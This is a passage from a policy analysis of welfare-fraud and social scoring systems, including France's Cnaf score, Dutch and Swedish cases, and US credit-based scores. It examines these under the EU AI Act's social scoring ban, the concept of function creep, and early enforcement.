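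Rotterdam held most of this information lawfully, since a welfare office that helps people find work has good reason to record how well they speak Dutch. This makes the case harder than the Commission's examples. The data came from the same office and the same claimants, so an agency could argue that the contexts were related. But the office had collected the language data to help people find jobs, and language has no bearing on how much benefit a person is owed. The Commission's test for household allowances refers to the data relevant to allocating the benefit, so the language data should probably count as irrelevant under that test.

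### The French family benefits score

France's national family benefits fund, Cnaf, runs the largest of these systems. Since 2010, according to Amnesty International's *France* (2024), it has given every recipient of family and housing benefits a risk score between zero and one. La Quadrature du Net, the French digital rights group leading the legal challenge, says in its statement *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that the fund calculates more than 13 million scores a month from the data of over 32 million people.

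*Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, a question to the government from the member of parliament Catherine Couturier, describes the calculation. Each variable has a coefficient between -0.81 and +0.89. The system adds up the coefficients that apply to a household and converts the total into the score. If the conversion uses the standard logistic formula, a household with a total of -2 scores 0.12. One more characteristic with the highest coefficient would raise its total to -1.11 and about double its score, to 0.25.

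Cnaf's *Note explicative datamining* explains that the model looks for households likely to have received large overpayments, which are often honest mistakes rather than fraud. Local benefit offices also choose files for other reasons, such as inconsistencies in the data or a tip from a partner organisation. Cnaf reported 29.2 million checks in 2025 and €508.8 million of detected fraud, up from €449.2 million the year before, but those totals cover every method and do not show how much the model contributed.

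The fund's ethics committee asked why the model looks for overpayments and not underpayments. Cnaf replied that claimants or the offices eventually correct 90% of underpayments, compared with 40% of overpayments. This reason is sensible for an agency that wants its accounts to balance, but it means the model sends inspectors mainly to households that may have to pay money back.

#### The case before the Conseil d'État

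La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024) challenged the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Fifteen organisations filed the case on 15 October 2024, and ten more joined in January 2026. They argue that the system breaches data protection law and discriminates. According to La Quadrature du Net, a person's score rises if they have a low income, are unemployed, or receive the minimum income or disability benefits. In October 2025, France's ombudsperson, the Défenseur des droits, gave the court an opinion supporting the discrimination claim.

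The Commission would call most of these variables relevant. Cnaf needs a claimant's income and employment status to calculate her benefits, and it does not have to buy the data. Overpayments are probably also more common where benefits depend on incomes that change from month to month, since there is more to report and more to get wrong. So the model may well be accurate, and it may pass the context test, while still sending most inspectors to poor households.

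Cnaf left gender and nationality out of both its old and new models, and presents this as evidence that neither discriminates directly. In their reply brief, filed by La Quadrature du Net, the claimants argue that gender comes back in through family status. Most lone parents are women, so the claimants say that targeting lone parents is direct sex discrimination. That argument is ambitious, because many lone parents are men and courts usually treat such a rule as indirect discrimination, which an agency can justify. The indirect claim looks stronger, and in a 2025 study that the claimants obtained, Cnaf itself acknowledged discriminatory effects.

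The fund's director, Nicolas Grivel, has said that it does not target lone parents. The Connexion's *Benefit controls in France* reports his explanation that families in fragile positions had more inspections because there were more of them among claimants. This would explain a higher number of inspections but not a higher inspection rate. If lone parents were 15% of claimants but 30% of those inspected, for example, he would need another explanation, such as a higher rate of overpayments.

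The claimants also rely on Article 22 of the GDPR. At a meeting in November 2025, an ethics working group of Cnaf warned that a court might treat the score as an automated decision if it largely determined who was inspected, even with a person involved. The group also thought that Cnaf would find it hard to avoid a debate about choosing files at random, and that an agency that rejects random checks must justify its targeting very rigorously.

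Cnaf introduced a new model in January 2026 and published its source code. This complicates the case, because the challenged decision dates from September 2024, when the fund still used the 2018 model. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court in February that it had asked for the 2018 model's code and received no answer. The group wants the Conseil d'État to refer the matter to the Court of Justice of the EU and expected a hearing in spring 2026. No ruling appears to have followed.

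#### Inspections that need no score

French benefit offices also inspect people at the request of the police. La Quadrature du Net (2026) puts the number at several thousand a year and says the police need only suspect someone of receiving benefits unlawfully. Police and benefit offices cooperate through local anti-fraud committees, which also let inspectors obtain information from police files, including what people said about their private lives as suspects or victims. A former inspector told the group that colleagues sometimes noted the number plates outside the home of a woman who claimed to live alone and asked the police who owned the cars.

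Few data are further from their original context than a victim's statement to the police. The social scoring ban does not apply, because nobody has calculated a score. An official who telephones a police station can therefore do something that might be unlawful if an AI system did it for every claimant. In November 2026 the group challenged the agreements between the agencies and the legislation behind them in court, relying partly on the GDPR.

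### Sweden's profile and the value of random checks

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning from 2013 to score people who claimed a benefit for staying at home with a sick child. High-scoring claims went to investigators, who could question employers and neighbours and hold up the payment. The agency would not explain how the system worked, giving much the same reason as the Dutch state had.

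The profile could still be tested because the agency had also investigated some claimants at random. In 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* analysed records of about 6,000 people investigated in 2017, some chosen at random and others by the profile. They found that the profile disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree, and was more likely to flag them wrongly. The inspectorate that first assembled the data had concluded in 2018 that the profile did not treat people equally, a conclusion the agency disputed.

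The agency stopped using the profile in 2025, while the Swedish data protection authority was investigating. The authority then closed the case because the system was no longer in use, so no court or regulator decided whether the profile had been lawful.

Random checks find fewer overpayments per inspection than checks guided by a risk score. But without them, an agency cannot know how common overpayments are among people its model rates as low risk, or whether the groups it inspects most make more mistakes. An agency that checked 500 people at random each year could at least respond to the objection that its score only detects fraud in the groups inspectors have always checked.

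### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems before it put a model into use. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* jointly reported the story in June 2025. The city wanted to replace part of the work of caseworkers, who decide which new welfare applications need a closer look. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 variables, including a person's assets, earlier applications for benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided obvious substitutes such as postcodes.

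The first version, trained on about 3,400 earlier investigations, still wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. The team corrected this by reweighting the training data so that cases that ran against the pattern, such as migrants whose applications had been in order, counted more, until a migrant background was no longer associated with a bad result.

The city then tested the model on almost 1,600 real applications in 2023. The model was biased again, but in a different way, now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did but was no better at finding applications with something wrong in them. Amsterdam ended the project that November.

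Amsterdam's pilot shows that limiting a model to relevant data does not ensure fair results. The city kept mostly to facts connected with a welfare claim, and the model's errors were still unequal. The pilot is weaker evidence that a fair fraud score is impossible, because it was small and new applicants may differ from past cases. The city discovered the problem before it relied on the model because it had run a trial and was willing to stop. If a score finds no more errors than staff do, it is hard to see what would justify inspecting people because of it.

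### If an irrelevant variable predicts fraud, is it relevant?

A statistician could reasonably say that relevance should be measured, and that any variable that improves the prediction is relevant, whatever officials think of it. The alternative is to rely on people's sense of what is connected with fraud, which has a poor record. A caseworker's note that someone looked untidy may seem relevant to the caseworker but not help predict fraud. Better predictions also mean fewer pointless inspections, which benefits honest claimants.

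Suppose an office pays benefits to 100,000 families, of whom 10,000 include a spouse with a foreign nationality. Overpayments occur in 3% of those families and 2% of the others. The office can inspect 1,000 families a year. If it chooses them at random, it will find about 21 overpayments and inspect about 97 honest families with a foreign spouse. If it inspects only families with a foreign spouse, it will find about 30 overpayments and inspect about 970 honest families, all with a foreign spouse. Targeting therefore finds about nine more overpayments than random selection, but makes honest families with a foreign spouse ten times as likely to be inspected.

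The variable does predict overpayments here, and the number of pointless inspections falls slightly, from 979 to 970, but more of them go to families with a foreign spouse. These families can do nothing to lower their risk, and they have no better reason than their neighbours to accept an inspection.

The second answer, that predictive power alone does not make data relevant, fits the AI Act better. The context test concerns where the data came from, which a strong correlation does not change. If predictive power were enough, the test would exclude only variables that don't help predict fraud, and a competent agency would drop those anyway. The Commission described a spouse's nationality as having no apparent connection to fraud, but did not call it a poor predictor.

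The irrelevant variable also usually stands in for a better one. Families with a foreign spouse might have more overpayments because some of them have income abroad that is not automatically reported to the office. The office could then ask every family about foreign income, or check the claims that mention it. That would cover a couple who are both citizens but rent out a flat in Spain, without singling out the many families whose foreign spouse works locally.

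Supporters of the first answer can object that this line is easy to cross without noticing. A model that isn't given nationality data may reconstruct it from language, address and family size, as the first version of Amsterdam's model appears to have done with other data. This is true, but it is a reason to test the results as well as limit the data. Discrimination law in effect already requires such testing for sex and ethnic origin. The ban goes further because it can also protect people who belong to no protected group, such as someone marked down for having no internet connection.

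On balance, an agency should have to show that a variable both predicts overpayments and has a visible connection to the benefit. The first condition would exclude the caseworker's remark about untidy clothes, and the second would exclude the spouse's passport. Neither would exclude low income, so the French case may depend more on discrimination law than on relevance.

### Why financial fraud detection is not high-risk

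An AI system that the ban doesn't cover may still face the duties for high-risk systems, unless it detects financial fraud. This exemption is in the high-risk entry on credit scores. Without it, the entry might have covered a bank's fraud detection, since the bank uses it to decide whom to do business with. The preamble to the AI Act describes the exempt systems more narrowly, as those provided for under EU law to detect fraud in financial services.

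EU law already requires payment firms to monitor transactions for fraud, so it would have been awkward to classify the tools they use for this as a high risk to their customers. Fraud checks also protect those customers, who may lose their savings if a bank reacts slowly. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and a fraudster could use that right to learn how he was detected.

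The last reason is the weakest, because an honest customer whose account is frozen especially needs an explanation. The legislators could have kept the duties on data quality and human oversight and relaxed only the duty to explain. A bank that wrongly flags 5% of its honest customers owes them little under the Act, although the GDPR still applies and the ban still forbids the bank from using irrelevant data.

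Welfare fraud scores do not share this exemption. A separate entry covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An agency might argue that a score for choosing inspections does none of these things, but it would struggle to use the Act's exception for preparatory tasks, which does not cover systems that profile people. In its 2026 review of the high-risk list, the European Commission recorded complaints that the entry does not explicitly mention systems for managing access to welfare and social housing, and left the point for later guidance and monitoring.

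Even if the entry covers such scores, Cnaf will have until August 2030 to comply with the duties, because its new model has been in use since January 2026. The deadline would come sooner if the fund significantly changed the model's design.

No entry on the high-risk list mentions tax audits, and the preamble says that systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings do not count as law enforcement systems, which are on the list. The tool for selecting tax returns that the Commission gives as a banned example would therefore move from the most heavily penalised category in the Act to one with no high-risk duties if the authority deleted the data on social habits and internet connections. It would still score every taxpayer in the country.

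## How permitted scores acquire new uses

A tax office that deletes irrelevant data from its scoring tool can add it back two years later, or let another office use the scores. Neither change requires a new system, and outsiders may never hear of it. Critics call this function creep, the gradual spread of a system or its data to new purposes.

### What counts as function creep

In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Koops (2021) noted that hundreds of publications a year use the term as a criticism, but he found none that analysed it. He defines function creep as a change in a data-processing system's "proper activity" (the job the system is there to do) that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to challenge. A change is transformative if the system ends up doing a different kind of job, and imperceptible if nobody properly acknowledges this, often because each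 step looked small. People can fairly contest such a change because the debate it called for never took place.

Ordinary improvement does not fit Koops's definition of function creep. A lender that retrains its credit score on newer loans may predict defaults better, but the score still serves the same purpose. Innovation can also change a system's purpose, but Koops argues that in function creep the promoters do not sufficiently acknowledge that the change needs discussion.

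A parliament that openly debates and passes a law giving a database a second purpose has avoided function creep, even if the law is bad. But legislators can vote publicly without recognising what they are changing. Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022) describes a 1970s Swedish law that allowed preventive phone tapping of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom Sweden could not deport, usually no more than three people a year. Legislators accepted it as a narrow exception. In 2007 the government gave the security service much wider powers, and cited the old exception to argue that they were no significant departure. The essay distinguishes this from weakening the safeguards on a system whose purpose stays the same. A welfare office would weaken safeguards in this way if it kept using a score to select inspections but stopped having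 an official check the files first.

A system that was unlawful from the start poses a different problem from a permitted one that acquires new uses. A Dutch court stopped SyRI, a system that searched combined government records for fraud. The court objected to how the law had set up the system, so better control of later uses would not have made it lawful.

Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that the idea treats reuse as an exception, when makers normally build algorithmic systems to be reused. For example, a system that controls access to company premises may later track attendance. The objection gives regulators a good reason to ask about likely later uses before a system starts, but it does not make every reuse equally acceptable. It is also compatible with Koops's remedy. As Kornweitz reports, Koops wants those responsible to assess regularly what a system does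 and, if that has changed, to justify the change or limit its effects.

### Four routes to a new use

A company can sell a score to new buyers without changing the model. General Motors presented Smart Driver as a way to drive more safely, and sold the data to brokers whose reports insurers used. A scorer can also add new data while keeping the same purpose, as a tax office does if it starts looking at taxpayers' internet connections.

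The owner of a score can later attach new consequences to it. A platform might first use a rating to order its search results and later use it to close accounts. When offices merge their databases, each record may stay accurate and serve its old purpose, but the combined file reveals things that no single office knew.

Under the AI Act's ban, a score can fail the context test if it is sold to a buyer in another area of life or starts using data from one, and it can fail the proportionality test if its consequences become harsher. A score can therefore become illegal even if its software stays the same. Such changes are less likely to trigger the high-risk duties, because systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, and selling an old score to new customers does not necessarily count as a significant design change.

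### US credit reports outside lending

American credit agencies built their files for lenders, and Fair Isaac introduced its general-purpose credit score, the FICO score, in 1989. Insurers already looked at some credit facts, such as bankruptcies, when selling home insurance. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), Fair Isaac released the first modern credit-based score for home insurance in 1993 and one for car insurance in 1995.

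Credit-based insurance scores were new scores built from existing data. Developers build them as lenders build credit scores, but they use the credit files to predict the cost of a customer's claims instead of repayment. Typical predictors are late payments, debts close to the credit limit, recent applications for credit and the length of the credit history. Insurers do not use the score to predict whether a customer will pay her premiums.

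Competition spread credit-based scoring among car insurers. Progressive used better predictions to find drivers whom its rivals were overcharging and offered them lower prices, which gave the rivals reason to improve their own predictions. By the time of the report, the 15 largest car insurers, with 72% of the market in 2005, all used credit-based scores.

The Federal Trade Commission found in its own database of car policies that the scores predict both the number of claims and their total cost, but it did not have enough evidence to say why. Using the scores raised the predicted risk of African Americans by 10% on average and of Hispanics by 4.2%, and lowered that of non-Hispanic whites by 1.6%. When the analysts controlled for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income, the first two increases were still 8.9% and 3.5%. Most of the effect therefore did not come from the scores acting as a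 proxy for race, although the same groups were still worse off.

Consumer groups rejected the report. They argued that insurers could price policies by hair colour if they did not have to show why a characteristic was connected with losses (Consumer Federation of America 2007). The comparison understates the evidence, since hair colour would presumably predict very little, but the demand for a visible connection is reasonable and close to what the European Commission asks for. A European car insurer that used card debt in an AI score would have trouble with the context test unless someone could explain what the debt had to do with driving.

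By June 2006, 48 states had regulated insurers' use of credit data. Most of these rules drew on a 2002 model act, which forbids insurers to raise a price or refuse a policy solely because of credit information. An insurer can comply by also considering the customer's age. The model act also requires insurers to tell applicants that they use credit information, explain adverse decisions and recalculate the price after a correction. California and Massachusetts bar insurers from using credit history to set car insurance prices.

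#### Hiring

The Fair Credit Reporting Act listed employment among its permitted purposes in 1970, so employers' use of credit reports was lawful long before it became controversial. Demos, a think tank that campaigns against the practice, says credit reporting agencies marketed the reports aggressively as a way to judge an applicant's character or likelihood of stealing. Employers usually see a version of the report without the score.

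Estimates of how many employers check job applicants' credit vary with who conducts the survey. The Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), a professional body, found in 2010 that 13% of organisations checked all candidates and 47% checked some, according to a page of the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. In 2004, 61% had done so at least rarely. The 2012 survey put the share at 47% (Education Week 2012), while Security Magazine reported an employer survey that found only 16%. ACF's *Preemployment Credit Checks* (2024), a US government brief, estimates that about half of employers check, mostly for jobs that involve money or confidential data, and notes that surveys by employer and trade associations are the only estimates available.

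The evidence that credit history predicts conduct at work is much weaker than the evidence that it predicts insurance claims. Demos' *The Case Against Credit Checks* (2012) quotes an official of the credit agency TransUnion, who told Oregon legislators that the company had no research showing a statistical correlation between credit reports and job performance or fraud. TransUnion had a strong incentive to present such research if it had any. The EEOC's chief psychologist testified in 2010 that there was very little evidence of such a correlation, and a 2011 study found no link between low scores and financial crime at work.

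The economic model in *Employer Credit Checks* (Corbae and Glover, 2025) is more favourable to the use of credit checks in hiring. In the model, more productive workers tend to have better credit, so a check gives an employer useful information. Checks also create a poverty trap, because someone with poor credit struggles to find a job and cannot repair her credit without one. A ban removes the trap but makes it harder to match workers with jobs. An employer who wanted to rely on the model would still need to know how strong the link between credit and productivity is for the job in question.

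In a 2012 Demos survey of low- and middle-income households with credit card debt, one in four unemployed respondents said that a potential employer had asked to check their credit. One in ten said that an employer had refused them a job because of their credit.

States began to restrict employers' credit checks in 2007, starting with Washington. New York's governor signed a ban in December 2025 that took effect on 18 April 2026. Fuchs's *New York Is the Eleventh State to Restrict Employers' Use of Credit History* lists the ten earlier states. An older list by Demos already had eleven because it included Delaware, whose law binds only public employers. Most of these laws allow exceptions for certain jobs, such as those that involve handling money.

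*No More Credit Score*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper, found that bans on employer credit checks increased employment among residents of the areas with the lowest credit scores. Demos puts the gain at 2.3% to 3.3%. But employers also began asking for more education and experience, and the changes left people under 22 and Black workers relatively worse off. Employers who lose one signal will look for another, which may put some applicants at a greater disadvantage.

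#### Renting

Landlords can also lawfully buy credit reports on applicants. There is little evidence that the reports predict who will pay the rent, and many credit files contain no rent payments, so ten years of paying on time may not show up. Companies now sell landlords tenant scores based partly on credit history. One of these companies, SafeRent, settled a class action in Massachusetts in 2024 for about $2.3 million. The tenants argued that its score counted debts unrelated to renting and ignored the housing vouchers that would have covered much of their rent. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing, but agreed that for five years it would not show landlords a score for most applicants with vouchers.

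Function creep is an awkward name for this history because little of it was hidden. Congress had approved the use of reports in insurance and hiring, and the agencies advertised these uses. The insurance score comes closest to Koops's definition, because legislators drafted their model act nine years after the first score went on sale.

### The Dutch blacklist

The Dutch tax authority's Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or fraud signalling facility, began as an internal application in which officials recorded proven fraud and signs of possible fraud. The authority and its benefits branch process millions of tax returns and benefit applications a year, as the state secretary for finance told parliament (Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021)), so a record of which ones needed a second look was useful.

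According to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*, an anonymous report from an angry neighbour or a jealous ex could be enough to put someone on the blacklist, and nobody could get off it. Officials often failed to record when an investigation had cleared someone, so the suspicion remained.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), the Dutch data protection authority's decision to fine the minister of finance, describes what an entry in FSV could lead to. Officials consulted FSV when they assessed tax returns and benefit applications, decided on fines for people who owed money and designed risk models. People on the list might face closer checks, receive a less favourable tax assessment or be refused a housing or childcare benefit. The tax authority automatically rejected some people's requests for a personal payment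 plan or debt settlement because they were listed. It also shared data with other public bodies and private parties.

A note about a suspicious tax return could therefore stop a family from paying off a benefit debt in instalments. Those affected did not know why, because the tax authority did not tell them about the list even when they asked to see their data. By January 2022 it had written to about 200,000 of them, but only about half of these had learned why they were listed.

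FSV contained more than 540,000 signals about more than 270,000 people, including hundreds of children. The tax authority also found instructions and messages that treated nationality, large medicine deductions by taxpayers whose surnames ended in "-ić", and gifts to mosques as signs of fraud.

The data protection authority found no legal basis for the list. Tax law let officials collect data for checks in particular cases, but was too imprecise to justify a separate, permanent collection of this size. The authority also found that the purposes of the list had never been properly specified. This makes it harder to describe FSV as function creep, because it had no clear original purpose to depart from. The decision gives no dates for the separate uses, so it is hard to know how many existed in November 2013, when the list began. FSV was probably both unlawful from the start and an example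 of a record that was made for one decision and came to determine others.

The tax authority concluded in its own assessment in January 2019 that FSV did not comply with the GDPR, but it kept the system running. It consulted its internal privacy officer only a year later, after journalists had begun asking questions. According to the lawyers van Aar and van der Bruggen, the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws made the list public. The tax authority switched FSV off on 27 February 2020.

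The €3.7 million fine in April 2022 was the largest the data protection authority had imposed until then. Of this, €1 million was for missing legal grounds, €750,000 for unspecified purposes and €750,000 for incorrect data. The rest was for poor security, the late request for advice and keeping data too long. A planned temporary replacement for FSV went on hold after the authority criticised it as insufficiently lawful and transparent (Computable). The Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled that one person whom the ministry had refused compensation could challenge the refusal in court (Future of Privacy Forum).

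The AI Act's ban would probably not have covered the list itself, because the list, like the Chinese court blacklist, did not need AI. The ban could have applied to an AI risk model that used the entries, and such a model would have been hard to justify under the proportionality test if an anonymous tip was enough to make someone lose a benefit.

### The cases compared

The table lists these two histories alongside other cases. "None known" means that no later use of the score, and no data from elsewhere, has come to light as part of the complaint about it.

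| Case | First purpose | Later use or data | Who brought it to light | Legal ground | Time until it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit reports | Lending | Insurance, hiring, renting | No exposure needed | State laws on insurance and hiring | Continues in most states |
| GM's Smart Driver | Safer driving | Sale to brokers, car insurance prices | Newspaper | Deception and privacy laws | About 9 years |
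| Arity's phone tracking (disputed) | Weather, fuel price and family apps | Driving scores for insurers | Newspaper, then Texas | Deception and privacy laws | Case pending |
| Thomson Reuters's CLEAR | Record searches, excluding hiring | A state agency's hiring decision | Rejected applicant | None, her claim failed | Not known |
| FSV | Recording signs of fraud | Refused payment plans, outside sharing, risk models | Newspaper and broadcaster | Data protection law | Just over 6 years |
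| SyRI | Finding fraud in combined records | None known | Civil rights groups | Right to private life | Under 6 years |
| Dutch childcare benefit model | Finding errors and fraud | None known | Parents and journalists, then regulator | Data protection law | Fined after about 8 years |
| Rotterdam's welfare model | Choosing whom to investigate | Language data held for job support | City's audit office | None, city withdrew it | 4 years |
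| Sweden's benefit profile | Choosing claims to investigate | None known | Inspectorate, then journalists | None, regulator closed its case | About 12 years |
| Cnaf's score | Finding overpayments | None known | Rights groups | Data protection and equality law, undecided | Running since 2010 |
| Deliveroo's ranking | Giving couriers priority for shifts | None known | Trade unions | Equality law | 11 months after unions sued |
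| Foodinho's score | Giving couriers priority for shifts | None known | Data protection regulator | Data protection and labour law | Little change 3 years after first fine |

In six of the 12 cases, the complaint was about the original design. In the other six, data or scores moved to another use, but few of these cases fit Koops's definition well. American agencies sold credit reports openly. General Motors began selling driving data in the year it launched Smart Driver, which left little time for a gradual change of use. One customer used CLEAR for a purpose its contract forbade, and Rotterdam reused the language data when it built its model. FSV, which had no lawful purpose to begin with, is the closest match.

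A rule that only required monitoring for gradual change would therefore have missed most of these problems. A check before launch would have been more useful in the design cases, and also in the General Motors case if the check had covered the company's contracts with brokers as well as what the company told drivers.

Journalists first exposed the three cases in which a company or agency passed on people's data without their knowledge or kept a secret list: General Motors, Arity and FSV. Rights groups and unions challenged SyRI, Cnaf and Deliveroo, where people knew that a system was ranking or selecting them even if they did not know how. Public watchdogs had more success with Rotterdam, Sweden and Foodinho. None of the organisations using these scores exposed the problem themselves, and the tax authority's internal warning about FSV led to no change for a year.

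These proportions are weak evidence about scoring in general. Each case is known because somebody complained, sued, investigated or talked to a reporter. Four of the 12 are Dutch, more likely because Dutch journalists and courts are persistent than because Dutch software is unusually bad. Hidden reuse is probably more common than the table shows, because it is hard to notice. A courier sees his shifts disappear, but a driver whose premium rises by €8 a month has no reason to suspect her weather app. Harmless reuse is missing because nobody sues a bank for using its fraud scores to warn customers about a scam. A better estimate would require a regulator to pick, say, 50 scoring systems at random and compare what each one does now with its owner's original stated purpose.

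## How the bans have been enforced so far

Few European regulators could have ordered a comparison like that under the AI Act before August 2026, because the Act's supervision rules started to apply 18 months after its ban on social scoring. The Future of Privacy Forum dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2025, but the European Commission wrote in May 2026 that the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August 2026. Both dates have a basis in the Act, which took effect in stages.

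| Date | What began to apply | Effect on a scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban | Banned scoring became illegal |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on fines and on naming national authorities | A state could fine a breach if it had an authority and a national law on fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Rules on supervision and complaints | Authorities gained the Act's inspection powers |

For the first six months of the ban, no one could be fined for breaking it. The Commission noted in its Guidelines that people could still ask a national court for an injunction. To do that, they would have had to know that an AI system had scored them. No such request appears to have reached a judgment.

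In the following year, the risk of a fine depended on the country. Denmark had an act in force on 2 August 2025 that set fines and a five-year limitation period, according to *EU AI Act Implementation*. A Danish company that ran a banned score that September could face a fine as late as 2030. In a state that had not yet passed rules on fines, the same conduct may go unpunished, since a state cannot normally fine someone for an act that carried no penalty at the time.

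### Who supervises which scorers

Three kinds of supervisor now share enforcement of the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. It also supervises systems built into the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions, and national authorities oversee everyone else.

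The AI Office would examine any AI trust score for guests that Booking.com built into its site, because Booking.com is a designated platform. A national authority would examine an identical score on a small rental site, as well as scores used by a welfare office, an insurer or a landlord.

The AI Office's online complaint tool only covers the providers it supervises, so someone with a grievance about a welfare score has to find her national authority. The AI Act lets her complain there, but only requires the authority to take her complaint into account in its supervision. A data protection authority has to tell a complainant the outcome of her complaint, and she can go to court if it does nothing.

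She may also have trouble finding the authority. States had until 2 August 2025 to name theirs, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that some had not formally done so a week before the deadline. The Commission keeps a list of national contact points, which are the countries' market surveillance authorities. In March 2026 the list covered eight of the 27 states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). Some states may have chosen an authority without appearing on the list, but the Commission wrote in May that designation was still under way. When enforcement began in August, the Commission was still reminding states to give their authorities enough resources.

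Denmark was better prepared. Its act, published in the legal database Retsinformation, divides enforcement of the bans among three bodies. The Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) enforces the ban on social scoring, and the data protection authority enforces the ban on predicting crimes from profiles. The courts' administration supervises the AI that courts use outside their judicial work. If a council scored residents on their trustworthiness and the police scored them on their risk of committing burglary, different authorities would investigate.

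Even in Denmark, a newspaper reader with a complaint about a score could easily have concluded, wrongly, that nobody would take it. In August 2026, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that the country had not yet named a supervisor and lacked a route for complaints. The article was mainly about the new transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes. The Danish act dealt only with the bans, as Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) notes, and further legislation was to cover the rest.

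### Who has to show that a score is legitimate

An inspector starts with very little evidence because the scorer holds nearly all of it. Under paragraph 171 of the Guidelines, the provider and the deployer are therefore expected to show that their scoring is legitimate. They would have to explain how the system works, what data it uses and why the resulting treatment is justified.

Suppose an electricity supplier buys an AI score and demands a €300 deposit from new customers who score badly. The inspector can establish fairly quickly that the supplier scores people and that some of them pay more as a result. The supplier must then show that the data are relevant to paying for electricity and that €300 is a reasonable precaution. The company that built the score must account for its own part. If neither can say what went into the score, the inspector has good reason to suspect a breach.

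Paragraph 171 is mainly a guide to how an inspector is likely to react if a scorer has no explanation. The Guidelines do not bind courts, and if the supplier challenged a fine, the authority would normally have to prove the breach, as competition authorities do. Other laws put more of the burden of proof on the scorer than the AI Act does. The GDPR makes an organisation responsible for demonstrating that it complies, and Italian equality law required Deliveroo to justify its ranking of couriers once the unions had shown that discrimination was likely.

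An honest scorer may have no explanation because no rule required it to record one. The AI Act requires documentation only for high-risk systems, and for the uses in Annex III the requirement starts in December 2027. It might not apply to the electricity supplier even then, since respondents to a Commission consultation complained that the high-risk list does not clearly cover scores that decide who gets a utility contract. Keeping records would still be wise, given the size of the fines for breaching the ban.

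### The first inspections and warnings

In September 2026, the Danish agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections of banned AI practices, which covered telemarketing among other industries. It is unclear whether any of them concerned social scoring. The inclusion of telemarketing suggests a different ban that the agency also enforces, on using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, because call centres can buy software that analyses their employees' voices for stress or friendliness. But telemarketers may also score the people they ring, and the ban on social scoring could apply if a score built from unrelated data led to worse terms for some of them.

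The agency has also published separate guidance on social scoring, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der foretager social bedømmelse*, so Danish companies and public bodies can read about the ban in their own language. The Dutch data protection authority prepared by inviting public comment on how to interpret the ban. A consultation can identify doubtful cases before inspectors encounter them, but it doesn't settle how the ban applies to them.

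In December 2024, before the ban applied, two members of the European Parliament asked the Commission about the AI that Denmark's benefits authority used to find fraud. They wrote in *Use of artificial intelligence and social scoring by Danish social security authority* (Ohisalo and Søvndal, 2024) that the system reportedly relied on social scoring and risked discriminating against certain groups. Their question started no legal proceedings. If someone complained about the system now, one Danish public body would have to investigate another.

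An early Italian case involved one of the Act's other bans. Myndoor, a company near Milan, developed a plug-in that analysed workplace messages on Slack and Microsoft Teams to infer how stressed employees were. In May 2026 the Italian data protection authority warned the company that it might breach both the GDPR and the AI Act, but did not fine it, according to PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026). Italy had made its cybersecurity agency generally responsible for market surveillance under the Act, but the data protection authority could act because the plug-in processed personal data.

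In March 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum found no enforcement of the ban on social scoring, and no authority appears to have announced any since. There also appear to be no cases under the Texas ban on scoring by public bodies, which only the state's attorney general can enforce.

### The Commission's first review of the bans

The Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the list of bans needs changing. The Commission would propose a new ban only if an AI practice undermined EU values or fundamental rights, no existing ban covered it, and other EU law left a gap. In its first review, COM(2026) 234 of May 2026, the Commission drew on the views of member states, a public consultation and a database of AI incidents.

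Most member states that attended a meeting in May 2025 saw no need to change the list, and nine confirmed this in writing. They cited a lack of practical experience, since the bans had applied for only three months.

Of the 547 responses to the consultation, 150 came from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. Just over 10% of respondents suggested additional bans. The Commission reported that a significant number considered the list sufficient, but that number included everyone who left the question blank.

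The incidents came from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which uses AI to collect reports, mostly from the press. It listed 3,791 incidents between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. The Commission took a closer look at roughly 1,100 incidents, about 30% of the total, and about two thirds of those either fell under the bans or were similar enough to check. It named live biometric identification and emotion recognition at work as examples that the bans seemed to cover already.

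This database could show little about social scoring. Newspapers are more likely to report a fake video of a politician than a higher insurance premium, and some entries were too brief for the Commission to classify. The ban had also applied for only the last four of the 17 months, and many of the incidents happened outside Europe.

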